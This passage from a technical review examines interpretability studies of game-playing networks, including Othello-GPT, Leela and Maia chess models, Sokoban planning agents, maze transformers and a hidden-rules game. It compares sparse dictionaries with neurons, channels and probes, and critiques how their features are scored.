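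The team ran a stricter test of whether the formulas identify the right neurons for one particular reason a move is legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose formulas matched the first pattern, then checked positions where only that pattern applied and positions where only the second did. The table shows how often the move's probability fell to a small fraction of its original value. It leaves out the 12 squares around the centre, where the method worked less well.

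| Probability fell below | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |
| 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The effect is specific, about ten times as frequent at the strictest level. It is also incomplete, because in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms are at work. They mention disc-flipping circuits described by other researchers, which don't follow rules of this form.

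In their appendix, they also trained a probe for each square after layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new one. The new probe scored 33%, which they describe as no better than random. The network therefore appears to hold no second linear copy of the board. The 33% is odd, because guessing each square's most common state should score at least that and usually more, so they may have weighted the three states equally. If the result holds, a dictionary that splits the known directions badly can't have found the same information in other directions.

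### What a dictionary adds to readable neurons

Some neurons in this network can already be described by a formula, so a dictionary trained on it may add little for the legal-move patterns in layers 5 and 6. An MLP neuron that fires exactly when one of a few diagonals makes G1 a legal move is about as interpretable as any feature could be, and the network itself uses it.

Dictionaries are more useful in the residual stream, where the network stores the board. Its coordinates have no special status, and the single-square directions generally don't line up with them. Dictionaries could also help with the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 that the trees explained less well. Some of those neurons may depend on five or more conditions at once, which is too many for trees of this depth, or on quantities that vary smoothly. Others may take part in codes spread over several neurons, which transcoders are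 designed to handle. Singh and colleagues' open-source tool, which lists the neurons for a given rule, could be used to test a transcoder. A useful one should recover the known rules and reveal something new about the remaining neurons.

A tree can use only the facts it is given, while an SAE isn't limited to a preset list. The interim report describes "clock" neurons that fire according to the number of moves played, which isn't among the 320 facts. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports SAE features for tile stability in its own Othello network. Tile stability is a strategic property that isn't among the square states, although a careful programmer could add it.

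The interim report raises the concern that Othello-GPT is too large for its task. Its 25 million parameters are enough to learn a great many rules separately and give them their own neurons. Dictionaries were invented for networks that have more concepts than neurons, and that problem may hardly arise here. The report suggests training smaller networks on Othello to see whether their features start to overlap. It also notes that a network of the same size can learn chess, which has a vastly larger game tree and should leave less spare capacity. The neuron baseline described earlier is consistent with this, since undecomposed neurons did better on the board scores in Othello than in chess.

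## Chess engines: features read square by square or pooled over the board

The transcript models work out the board from a list of moves, so a dictionary trained on them gets one vector for each point in the game. Chess networks that receive the board directly may instead hold 64 vectors, one per square, or a few vectors that each cover the whole board. The researcher must choose whether to give the dictionary these vectors one at a time or averaged together, and that choice largely determines what a single feature can mean. The same choice arises for convolutional agents, whose activations form a grid.

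### One vector per square, or one per board

Suppose a network marks an opponent's knight with the same direction on every square. A dictionary trained on the vectors for single squares then needs only one feature for opponent's knights. The feature has one strength per square, so a person can draw its 64 strengths as a map of the board that shows where the knights are. Twelve such features cover the six piece types in both colors, whereas the dictionary of a model trained on game transcripts needs 768, one for each piece on each square. In Othello-GPT, a direction had to combine a state with a square, but here each vector's place in the sequence already gives the square, so the dictionary only has to learn the state.

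Now suppose the researcher averages the 64 vectors before training:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_s x_s .$$

A knight on f3 and a knight on a8 each add $d/64$ to the average, so the average reflects how many knights there are but not where they are. In a real network, the average may keep some information about location, because each square's vector also encodes which square it came from. But a feature of the pooled vector has only one strength per board, so it can indicate a square only if it is specific to that square.

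The engines also avoid the problem that made the colour probes fail on Othello-GPT. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains that Leela's input is already encoded relative to the player, with pieces labelled as the player's or the opponent's and the board rotated so that the player's side is always in the same place.

### Future moves stored on their squares

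A map of 64 strengths is useful only if the vector for h4 holds information about h4. Attention can move information between squares, so the network could store what it computes about h4 on another square. Jenner and colleagues tested this for a demanding kind of information, the later moves that Leela predicts. They used its policy network, which picks a move from a single evaluation of the board.

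They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line. They removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In their running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move.

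For each puzzle, they made a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an added piece, chosen to disrupt Leela's answer but not the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced one square's activation at one layer with the activation from the corrupted copy. In layer 10, replacing the activation on the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activation on the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the corrupted square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

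One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe modelled on the head predicted the third move's target square from the first move's with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These are averages over every puzzle that passed the filter, so they don't depend on a few attractive positions. But the filter is strict, keeping only puzzles that Leela solves, and it favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, and the effects were weaker where it didn't. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the result to later moves, reporting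 traces of the fifth and seventh. Probe accuracy on the seventh move is low but still higher than on a random network, and how much the future squares matter varies widely between sets of puzzles.

So the square is a sensible unit, and a dictionary trained on single squares might find features for future moves. Such features are harder to score than a feature for a knight on f3. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations to Leela's move-choosing output to see which move the network would make if it stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer gives the winning move but the final layer gives a different one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 such puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved, and found the signs of look-ahead in both sets. The later layers seem to shift the choice toward safer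 moves, and steering against that shift recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

A middle-layer feature for a winning sacrifice can correctly describe what the network computes in a position, even if the network then plays a quiet move. Anyone who scores the feature against the move played will count that activation as an error.

### A sparse substitute for every layer of Leela

Lin and colleagues trained dictionaries on BT4, a newer and larger Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 numbers per square. In each layer, they built a transcoder as a sparse substitute for the MLP and a low-rank sparse attention module, or Lorsa, as a sparse substitute for attention. A Lorsa splits attention into many simple units, each of which attends to squares in its own pattern and produces a single number. Each transcoder and each Lorsa has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any one square.

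The 30 substitutes have 491,520 features in total. On one board, each substitute has 1,920 activations, 30 on each of the 64 squares, and the whole set has 57,600. The board has at most 32 pieces. Much of this activity concerns threats, plans and the relations between pieces, so it isn't redundant, but there are too many active features for anyone to read a position by going through them.

The substitutes are only moderately faithful. Each has an average error below 0.3 times the average length of the output it copies, and each explains more than 60% of the variance. The attention substitutes in the middle layers are the weakest. Explained variance is the stricter measure because much of an output can be constant, and the decoder's fixed offset reproduces that part on its own. If a layer sat exactly at both limits, the squared error would be 9% of the output's squared length but 40% of the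 output's variance, so over three quarters of the squared length would be constant.

Lin and colleagues tested each substitute on how well it reconstructs its own layer's output. They didn't swap in all 30 at once and have the network play. Errors that are tolerable in one layer could add up over 15 layers, so nobody knows whether a Leela made only of these features would still play well, or which of its decisions would change. Their causal experiments avoid this problem by keeping the original network and adding or subtracting single features.

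### Twenty-one features with a rule

For 21 of the features, the team wrote rules that code can check on each square, then measured precision and recall. They counted a feature as active when it exceeded 10% of its maximum strength. The table lists eight of these features, with layers counted from 0 and F1 scores calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Layer | The feature should fire on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
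|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 | an enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| 8 | squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% | 0.92 |
| 14 | the square the network's top move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | a queen that can be exchanged | 74.6% | 49.5% | 0.60 |
| 3 | a rook or queen lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% | 0.20 |
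| 1 | a square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| 14 | the square the network's top move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0.03 |

Features for simple facts about pieces and how they move score high. Features for tactics score lower, usually on recall, which Lin and colleagues attribute partly to feature splitting. They also point out that a yes-or-no rule counts every faint activation on an irrelevant square as a false positive. Some of the rules also match their labels only loosely. The rule for a feature labeled "checkmate target" checks only whether the player's queen or rook could give check there, so the feature's precision of 64.5% measures something weaker than the label implies.

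The rules for the last layer use the network's own output as the answer. This is reasonable for a feature that represents the chosen move, since the rules of chess don't determine what Leela will play. Two other features in that layer fire on every square when Leela's estimate of the outcome is very good or very bad, so a single fact about the position takes up 64 activations. One vector for the whole board would be a better place to look for facts of this kind.

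The team chose the 21 features, about 0.004% of the total, because they had an interpretation worth testing. These features show that clean features for chess concepts exist in this network, but not what share of the dictionary is interpretable. The team gives no figure for that share, though it says some features remain hard to interpret, including some that are active very often.

Lin and colleagues also asked three chess players, one rated around 1000 and two above 2000, to score features from 1 to 5 on how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. This is the best evidence that the dictionary makes Leela easier to interpret. Lin and colleagues don't report how many features the players rated or how those features were chosen, so the averages may not represent the whole dictionary.

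Language models struggled to interpret the features reliably, even when given the board, the active squares and the squares that contributed most. The team adds that many features were easier to understand as part of a chain leading to a move than on their own.

### Features that need more than one square

A transcoder feature reads one square's vector. An attention feature collects information from elsewhere, so its map of active squares shows only where the information arrives. Its strength on square $i$ is

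$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is how much square $i$ attends to square $j$, and $w$ is the direction the feature reads there. Each term of the sum is one square's contribution, which makes a second map. One feature in layer 0 fires on the opponent's queen. The first map alone suggests a queen detector, but the second shows that the activation comes mainly from the player's own queen, so the feature describes a relation between the two. The three players rated the attention features without this second map, to keep the comparison blind, and that may account for their lower score.

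In the main case study, White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, which a bishop on d3 protects. Leela assigns this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it assigns to a pawn capture on g7. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, fire on h7 with a contribution from d3. Cutting the link from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of the mate to 23.4%, and subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. The three feature directions are nearly the same (cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs), so the separate dictionaries for these layers have learned much the same concept.

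Another feature fires on squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. It was active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

The clearest result involves the pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. When the team removed it from the board, Leela's probability for the mate rose to 91.7%. When they left it there and switched off the own-pawn feature on g2 alone, the probability rose to 90.6%. Editing one feature on one square had almost the same effect as editing the board, which is very strong evidence for what the feature means. This test requires a separate vector for each square, because a single "own pawns" feature in a pooled vector could not be edited to remove one pawn and leave the others.

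The team's explanation of why the pawn matters is less convincing. They argue that the pawn makes the queen on h3 look protected and the king look safe, so Leela plays a cautious move. But suppressing the protected-queen feature directly raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, and moving the threat signal from g2 to g7 cut the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature had an effect of 62 points, so most of it must come through features that the explanation leaves out.

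The position is also unusual, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and so rarely misses one. The team picked it, like their other cases, because it was interesting. Another case is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, the same sequence as in the example of Jenner and colleagues. In the team's analysis, features for a rook attack are active on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carries this information back to g6. This fits the earlier result well and adds named features to it, but it is a single position.

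Across many positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 features that most influenced Leela's first choice of move with the 100 that most influenced its second. The overlap was about 7%, against 0.2% for features drawn at random, and it fell to 1.6% where Leela strongly preferred its first choice. Over 1,000 random positions, the influential features were increasingly concentrated on the two squares of the chosen move in later layers. These results describe where influential features lie on the board and how much they are shared between moves, but they don't measure whether a person can understand the features.

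### Maia-2: one vector for the whole board

Maia-2 is a network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would play, including mistakes. It takes a board and two ratings as input. Convolutional layers turn the board into eight maps of 8 × 8 numbers, and the network converts each map into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each token in its two transformer blocks therefore represents a map of the whole board rather than a particular square.

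Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, trained SAEs on the output of the feed-forward layer (the MLP) in each block, averaged over the eight tokens. Each token is a map of the whole board, so averaging mixes the maps but keeps the squares distinguishable. Their linear probes show that a lot of location information survives. The probes on the pooled residual stream were about 96% accurate on 172 concepts, 128 of which concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders.

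The dictionary needs a separate feature for each square, as it does for Othello, so an attacked piece on e5 and an attacked piece on d4 are two concepts. In Leela, one feature could cover both, and its activation map would show which square the piece is on.

The SAEs use JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own learned threshold and stays off below it. The team tried dictionaries up to 16 times as wide as the activation and chose ones with 16,384 features. Like Karvonen and colleagues, they measured how well the best single feature matched each labelled concept, but they used ROC-AUC (the AUROC of the early Othello experiment) instead of F1-based coverage. Of the 93 concepts, 64 are about whether a given piece or pieces occupy a square, and 29 are about facts such as checks, open files and possible captures. The team kept the version of each dictionary with the highest total ROC-AUC. Because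 they selected for this score, it isn't independent evidence that the features are interpretable.

They then used the features to change how Maia-2 plays. Their test positions are ones where it blunders when asked to play like a weak player but finds the best move when asked to play like a strong one. The probes read the chess concepts about equally well at every rating, so the weaker play doesn't come from missing information. For each concept, the team ranked features by ROC-AUC, multiplied the strengths of the top few by a constant, and put the decoded result back into the network. They chose the number of features (1 to 20) and the multiplier (2 to 20) on training positions. These are the averages over 71 concepts on held-out positions:

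| | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move found, rating below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move found, rating 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| Best move found, rating 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

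The last two rows cover only the ratings at which Maia-2 originally got the position wrong. The gain for low ratings is substantial and was measured on all the held-out positions for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the features recover about two fifths as much as retraining the output layer does.

The random control is weaker than it looks. Steering multiplies a feature's existing activation, and most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive in any one position, so multiplying by twenty leaves them at zero. Many of the random trials will therefore have only replaced the eight tokens' outputs with one shared reconstruction. A stronger control would amplify features that are equally active but unrelated to the concept.

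The test also makes steering much easier by using only positions where the labelled concept is present and the best move deals with it, so the researcher already knows which concept to amplify. The steering uses up to 20 features at a time, and the result doesn't show what any one of them means. The result is good evidence that the dictionary contains directions that affect the right moves, but weaker evidence that a person could interpret its features one by one.

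### Why ROC-AUC flatters rare concepts

ROC-AUC is calculated from the rates at which a feature fires when the concept is present and when it is absent. Each rate is calculated within its own group, so neither depends on how common the concept is. This makes the score convenient for comparing concepts, and the researcher does not have to choose a threshold.

Someone reading a feature needs its precision, which does depend on how common the concept is. Take 10,000 positions, of which 1% have a certain fork. A feature catches 90 of the 100 forks and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 9,900 positions, or 990 times. It fires 1,080 times and is right 90 times, a precision of about 8%. If the feature is simply on or off, its ROC-AUC is

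$$\frac{1 + 0.90 - 0.10}{2} = 0.90 .$$

With the same two rates, the picture changes completely with the base rate:

| Share of positions with the concept | ROC-AUC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 50% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 8% | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Jiao and colleagues ranked their features on balanced sets, in which half the positions contained the concept, as in the first row. They also tested their probes on balanced sets, so the same caution applies. If a probe is right on 96% of positions with a concept and 96% of positions without it, its precision is about 20% when the concept occurs in 1% of real positions.

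ROC-AUC can also pick the wrong feature. The knight feature from the first section has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.24. If its 400 true cases occur among 40,000 positions, its ROC-AUC is about 0.62. The noisy fork feature gets 0.90, although eleven in twelve of its activations are false positives. F1 ranks the knight feature higher, at 0.38 against 0.15. Sparse dictionaries tend to produce precise, narrow features like the knight feature, so choosing the dictionary with the highest total ROC-AUC may favour broad features that are harder to name. This may not matter much for steering, because amplifying a loosely related feature can still push the network towards the right move.

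### Maia-3: forty features in arbitrary order

Maia-3 does the same job as Maia-2 but, like Leela, has one token per square. *Chessformer*, the Maia-3 paper, argues that this lets each token specialise in its own square, whereas a token that stands for a move or a channel has to represent the whole position.

They trained a cross-layer transcoder on an earlier checkpoint. Each of its features reads the activation before one layer's MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and later ones. Because a single feature can write to several layers, this method in principle suits Leela, where three layers had nearly identical features for a bishop's reach. Here the transcoder covers only layers 3 and 4 of 8 (counted from 0). The team chose these layers because computing power was limited and early checks suggested that they had the most interpretable content.

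The transcoder has an error of 1.6% on standardised outputs, far less than the Leela substitutes. It probably achieves this by using many more active features. Its reported sparsity is 0.90, and if that is the share of features that are off, hundreds are active on each square, compared with 30 in Leela.

Lin and colleagues chose features that they could interpret, and Jiao and colleagues chose the best match for each concept. The Maia-3 sample is simply the first 20 features from each layer, in an order that has nothing to do with their meaning, so it is the only one of the three that can give a rough share for the dictionary it comes from. Captions for 38 of the 40 break down like this:

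| | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Described | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| Not interpretable, or not fully | 2 | 5 | 7 |

About 82% of the features have a description. With so few features, the true share for these two layers could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds to nine tenths. The team picked layers that looked promising, so the share may well be lower in the other six.

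Many descriptions are specific, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank, or a square where the player's knight could give check. One is for an empty square next to a rook in the corner. That feature would be very hard to identify from a set of whole boards, because the boards will have many other things in common. The team reports that some features made no sense to them until they saw which square was active, though they don't say how many.

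Some captions name two concepts. One feature in layer 3 stands for "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", and one in layer 4 stands for either castling on the long side or a tension between two particular pawns. If a feature has to mean one thing, these two fail, and the share drops to 29 of 38, or 76%. Two other features in layer 3 have almost the same description, a square that pawns of both sides control. They may differ in a way the captions don't mention, or they may be one concept split in two.

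The team didn't test any of these captions with rules, though it could have tested most of them, since code can check whether a knight is pinned or a square is next to a cornered rook. Lin and colleagues ran this kind of check on 21 features in Leela and found that the labels for tactics often covered different squares from the features themselves. Some of the seven obscure features might also respond to things the board diagrams don't show, since Maia-3 normally receives the previous seven positions and both players' ratings along with the current board.

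## Sokoban, maze and hidden-rule agents: plans spread over a grid

An SAE takes vectors as input. A chess transformer with one token per square already produces a vector for each square, but many agents that learn from reward are convolutional networks, whose activations must first be divided into vectors. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the board and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights throughout. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. A layer has many channels, so its activation is a block of channels × height × width. With 32 channels on a 10 × 10 board, the block has 3,200 numbers, which can be divided into vectors in three ways.

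| Cut | Vectors per board | Numbers in each | What one feature can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per cell | 100 | 32 | a fact about one square, with a map of where it holds |
| Per channel | 32 | 100 | a shape on the board, such as a line or a corner |
| Flattened | 1 | 3,200 | any combination of facts and places |

A per-cell dictionary suits a convolution because the weights are the same at every square, so one wall feature should work for the whole board, like the piece features in Leela. But it can only find information that the network has gathered onto a single square. A per-channel dictionary finds shapes but loses their meaning, since a vertical line of walls and a vertical line of planned moves could activate the same feature. A flattened dictionary could in principle find a feature for a whole route, but it needs a separate wall feature for every square and gets only one training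 vector per board, compared with 100 for a per-cell dictionary. At 16 times the width of its input, it has about 164 million decoder weights, while a per-cell dictionary has 16,384.

### Planned moves, square by square

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied Sokoban agent is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three convolutional layers with memory, which it runs three times (three "ticks") before each move. It learns from reward alone and has no built-in model of what its actions do, yet it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move, which led people to suspect that it plans.

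Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with linear probes on a DRC that they trained on 8 × 8 boards. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe can also predict "never". The labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

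Each probe reads only the 32 numbers at its own square. The probes did far better than probes on the raw board, and giving them the surrounding 3 × 3 patch hardly helped. This supports splitting the activations by square, at least in this agent, because each square's numbers encode its own arrow. Drawn on the board, the arrows form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes grow from both ends as the ticks go by. When the agent was made to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions kept improving over the 15 extra ticks.

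To test whether the agent uses the arrows, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and an arrow direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level using the long route.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
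| Agent's route, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between vectors. Any large disturbance on the short route can probably divert the agent from it, so the box edits in layer 3 are the clearest evidence.

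In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on another DRC, using difficult 10 × 10 levels instead of handmade ones. Their box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, and editing its direction at one square changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rises to 82.5% if the edit has to work for only one of the three alternative directions, provided that it doesn't obviously ruin the level. The agent-direction probe also predicted fairly well, at 72.3%, but editing with it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser count.

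### The channels that hold the arrows

The probes are unnecessary in this network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same 10 × 10 agent by hand and found that many already hold the arrows. In a "box right" channel, for example, a square is strongly active if the agent will later push a box right from there. Editing the channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing with the probes.

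| Channels | Number | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Future box moves | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent moves | 10 | 53.2% |
| Next action, on the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, on every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Moves in several directions | 29 | – |
| Targets, boxes and the agent | 8 | – |
| No label | 21 | – |

The labels vary in quality. The team used a linear fit to predict each channel from the visible board and the future moves. The correlation was 66.4% for the box channels, 48.0% for the channels that combine directions and 40.2% for those with no label. A linear fit understates what the channels represent, but the results suggest that "combined" is a much looser description than "box right".

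The same paper explains how a route grows. A rough version for one row of the board, which leaves out the network's gates, is

$$a_{\text{new}}(x) = a(x) + w_f\, a(x-1) + w_b\, a(x+1) + s(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the strength of "box right" on square $x$. The term with $w_f$ extends a route forward from a box by one square, and the term with $w_b$ extends it backward from a target. The signal $s(x)$ comes from the visible board. It starts routes next to boxes and targets, and it is negative at obstacles. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes run straight until something blocks them.

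The kernels also carry negative values back along a route from a wall, which erases the route to a dead end and lets an alternative take over. If two directions compete on one square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. To test this backtracking, the team made the negative values next to a weakening route positive. This stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for moves within about ten steps, where negative values have other uses.

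As a further check, the team multiplied the kernel weights that carry the hidden state by 1.2. The original agent fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because activity fades along a long route, but the edited agent solved them up to 25 × 25. The team also erased what channels carried over from the previous step, leaving only what the network could recompute from the current view. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when applied to the 59 channels for future routes and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37. Four more agents trained from different starting weights had similar channels and kernels.

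### A dictionary against single channels

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compared SAE features with single channels on this agent, and the channels did better. The SAEs were per-cell, with 512 to 2,048 features, of which 4 to 16 were active on a square. They kept dictionaries that explained more than 90% of the variance and had readable features on inspection. These are the F1 scores for the last layer; the figure for the "down" channel is calculated from its precision and recall.

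| Concept | Best channel | SAE feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target square | 97.8% | 98.0% | – |
| Target or box not yet solved | 92.8% | 90.7% | – |
| Solved target | 93.0% | 91.6% | – |
| Next move is down | 88.7% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Next move is left | 85.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| Next move is right | 91.7% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

Averaged over all four directions, the SAE features scored 5.9 points lower than the channels. Every interpretable feature the team found in the dictionary already had its own channel.

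The "left" feature is more precise than the channel (96.1% against 85.5%) but has much lower recall (63.2% against 84.6%), so other features may cover the missing cases. The team compared only single features, whereas the board reconstruction score for chess combines them.

The comparison also favoured the channels. Judging by their numbering, the four move channels are the ones that the 2025 paper later labelled as showing the next action on every square, just before the output layer. That information should be the easiest in the network to read from a single channel. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the long-range route channels, where a dictionary might do better or worse.

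It makes sense for concepts to line up with channels here. The DRC's memory multiplies and squashes each channel separately, so a concept with its own channel passes through without mixing with others. A transformer's residual stream has no such preferred coordinates. The agent also seems to need few concepts per square, mostly objects and directions at two time scales, and it has 96 channels for them. An SAE that activates 8 features to describe 32 numbers also doesn't compress them much. Similarly, many neurons in Othello-GPT follow rules that people can read without a dictionary.

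SAEs can help interpret convolutional networks. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of an image-recognition network. The SAEs revealed curve detectors that weren't apparent from single neurons and split some neurons with several meanings into clearer parts. A network that has to recognize thousands of kinds of image probably packs more concepts into its channels than a Sokoban agent does.

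Misaligned channels may also have hurt the dictionary. The 2025 paper found that many of the agent's channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, and by different amounts. The 32 numbers at one cell can therefore describe several neighbouring squares, and a feature that combines two channels may mix information about two squares. Shifting every channel back before training the SAE would be easy to try.

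### Why a route isn't a feature

Suppose a box has to travel four squares right and four squares down across open floor. A per-cell dictionary needs two features for this, "push right from here" and "push down from here". Any shortest route is a pattern of eight arrows, and there are

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

such routes. With a second box that has a similar journey elsewhere, there are 70 × 70 = 4,900 combinations, still built from the same two features. No single per-cell feature distinguishes one route from another, because the difference lies in where the features are active.

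A flattened dictionary could have a feature for each route, and the sparsity penalty would favour this for the same reason that it favours merging squares in Othello. But most routes are rare, and each would need its own feature, even if it were only another route shifted one square to the left. A learned dictionary would more likely have features for common fragments, such as three pushes right along the top wall. These features would be readable, but they would not be plans either.

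A decoded route can contain errors even when its individual arrows are usually right. If each arrow is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a route of eight arrows is entirely right 66% of the time, and a route of twenty only 36% of the time. Bush and colleagues note that the plans they decode often have flaws, such as one missing arrow. A missing arrow would barely lower an average score per square, but it means that the box in the decoded plan never reaches its target.

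The arrows also don't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes, or its path from one box to the next, as the 2024 Sokoban paper points out. Each arrow belongs to a square, not to a particular box. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a long-term channel and copies it to a short-term one after the first push. The 2025 account still can't explain when the agent switches between boxes.

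Editing experiments also show that plans are spread over the grid. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. They suggest that some edits fail because only one square is changed, which leaves contradictory arrows on the others. The chess network Leela also stores information about future moves on the squares involved, so a line of play would have to be pieced together from several squares.

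### Mazes written out as text

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented dictionary study on mazes. It examines transformers trained on mazes written as text, rather than a reinforcement-learning policy or a convolutional network. The text lists every open connection between neighbouring squares, each followed by a semicolon, then gives the start, the goal and the shortest path. The study covers two models, Stan and Terry, each with 512 numbers per activation. Stan, which has learned position codes, solved 96.6% of mazes, and Terry, which has rotary codes that encode relative position, solved 94.3%.

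They trained SAEs four times as wide as the activation on the residual stream after the first layer. To find the features for a connection, they trained a decision tree to predict, from the feature strengths at a semicolon, whether the text had just named that connection. In Terry, one feature was enough for each connection. In Stan, each connection took two, a general semicolon feature and one specific to the connection. The tree is a fair test because it can combine features, so it could find Stan's code, which a search for the single best feature might have understated.

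The format makes this a nearly ideal case for a sparse dictionary. Each connection has its own semicolon, so the activation there mainly has to record one of a few dozen possible connections, whereas a single activation in Othello-GPT holds the state of 64 squares. Even so, about 21 features were active on average in Terry and 28 in Stan.

The team then switched connection features on or off and checked whether the model solved the altered maze. Switching a feature on worked better than switching one off. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. Removing one always failed, but this was because the mazes in that test had longer connection lists than Stan could handle. The features also agreed with what the attention heads write at the semicolons, which is independent evidence for them. The study didn't compare the features with raw neurons, so it doesn't show whether the dictionary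 was needed.

For convolutional policies trained on Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games, the clearest findings come from raw channels. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* recounts that earlier researchers found "cheese channels" in an agent trained on Maze, a game in which a mouse looks for cheese, and redirected the agent by selectively ablating them. The paper extends this work to Heist, a game with several keys to collect, and describes channels in which regions of interest are strongly negative, then become much more positive once the agent collects the item. A dictionary trained on such a policy would have to improve on these channels, as in Sokoban.

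There is some evidence that SAEs work on reward-trained networks. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, applied them to a network that had learned to estimate the value of actions in a simple task and found several interpretable features.

### Hidden rules and a loss that predicts actions

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) is a more ambitious dictionary study. It uses the Game of Hidden Rules, in which an agent puts coloured shapes into four buckets and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The game follows one of two rules. Under the first, circles go in bucket 0 and squares in bucket 2. Under the second, circles go in bucket 1 and squares in bucket 0. Stars and triangles also go in different buckets under the two rules, so a single attempt reveals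 which rule applies.

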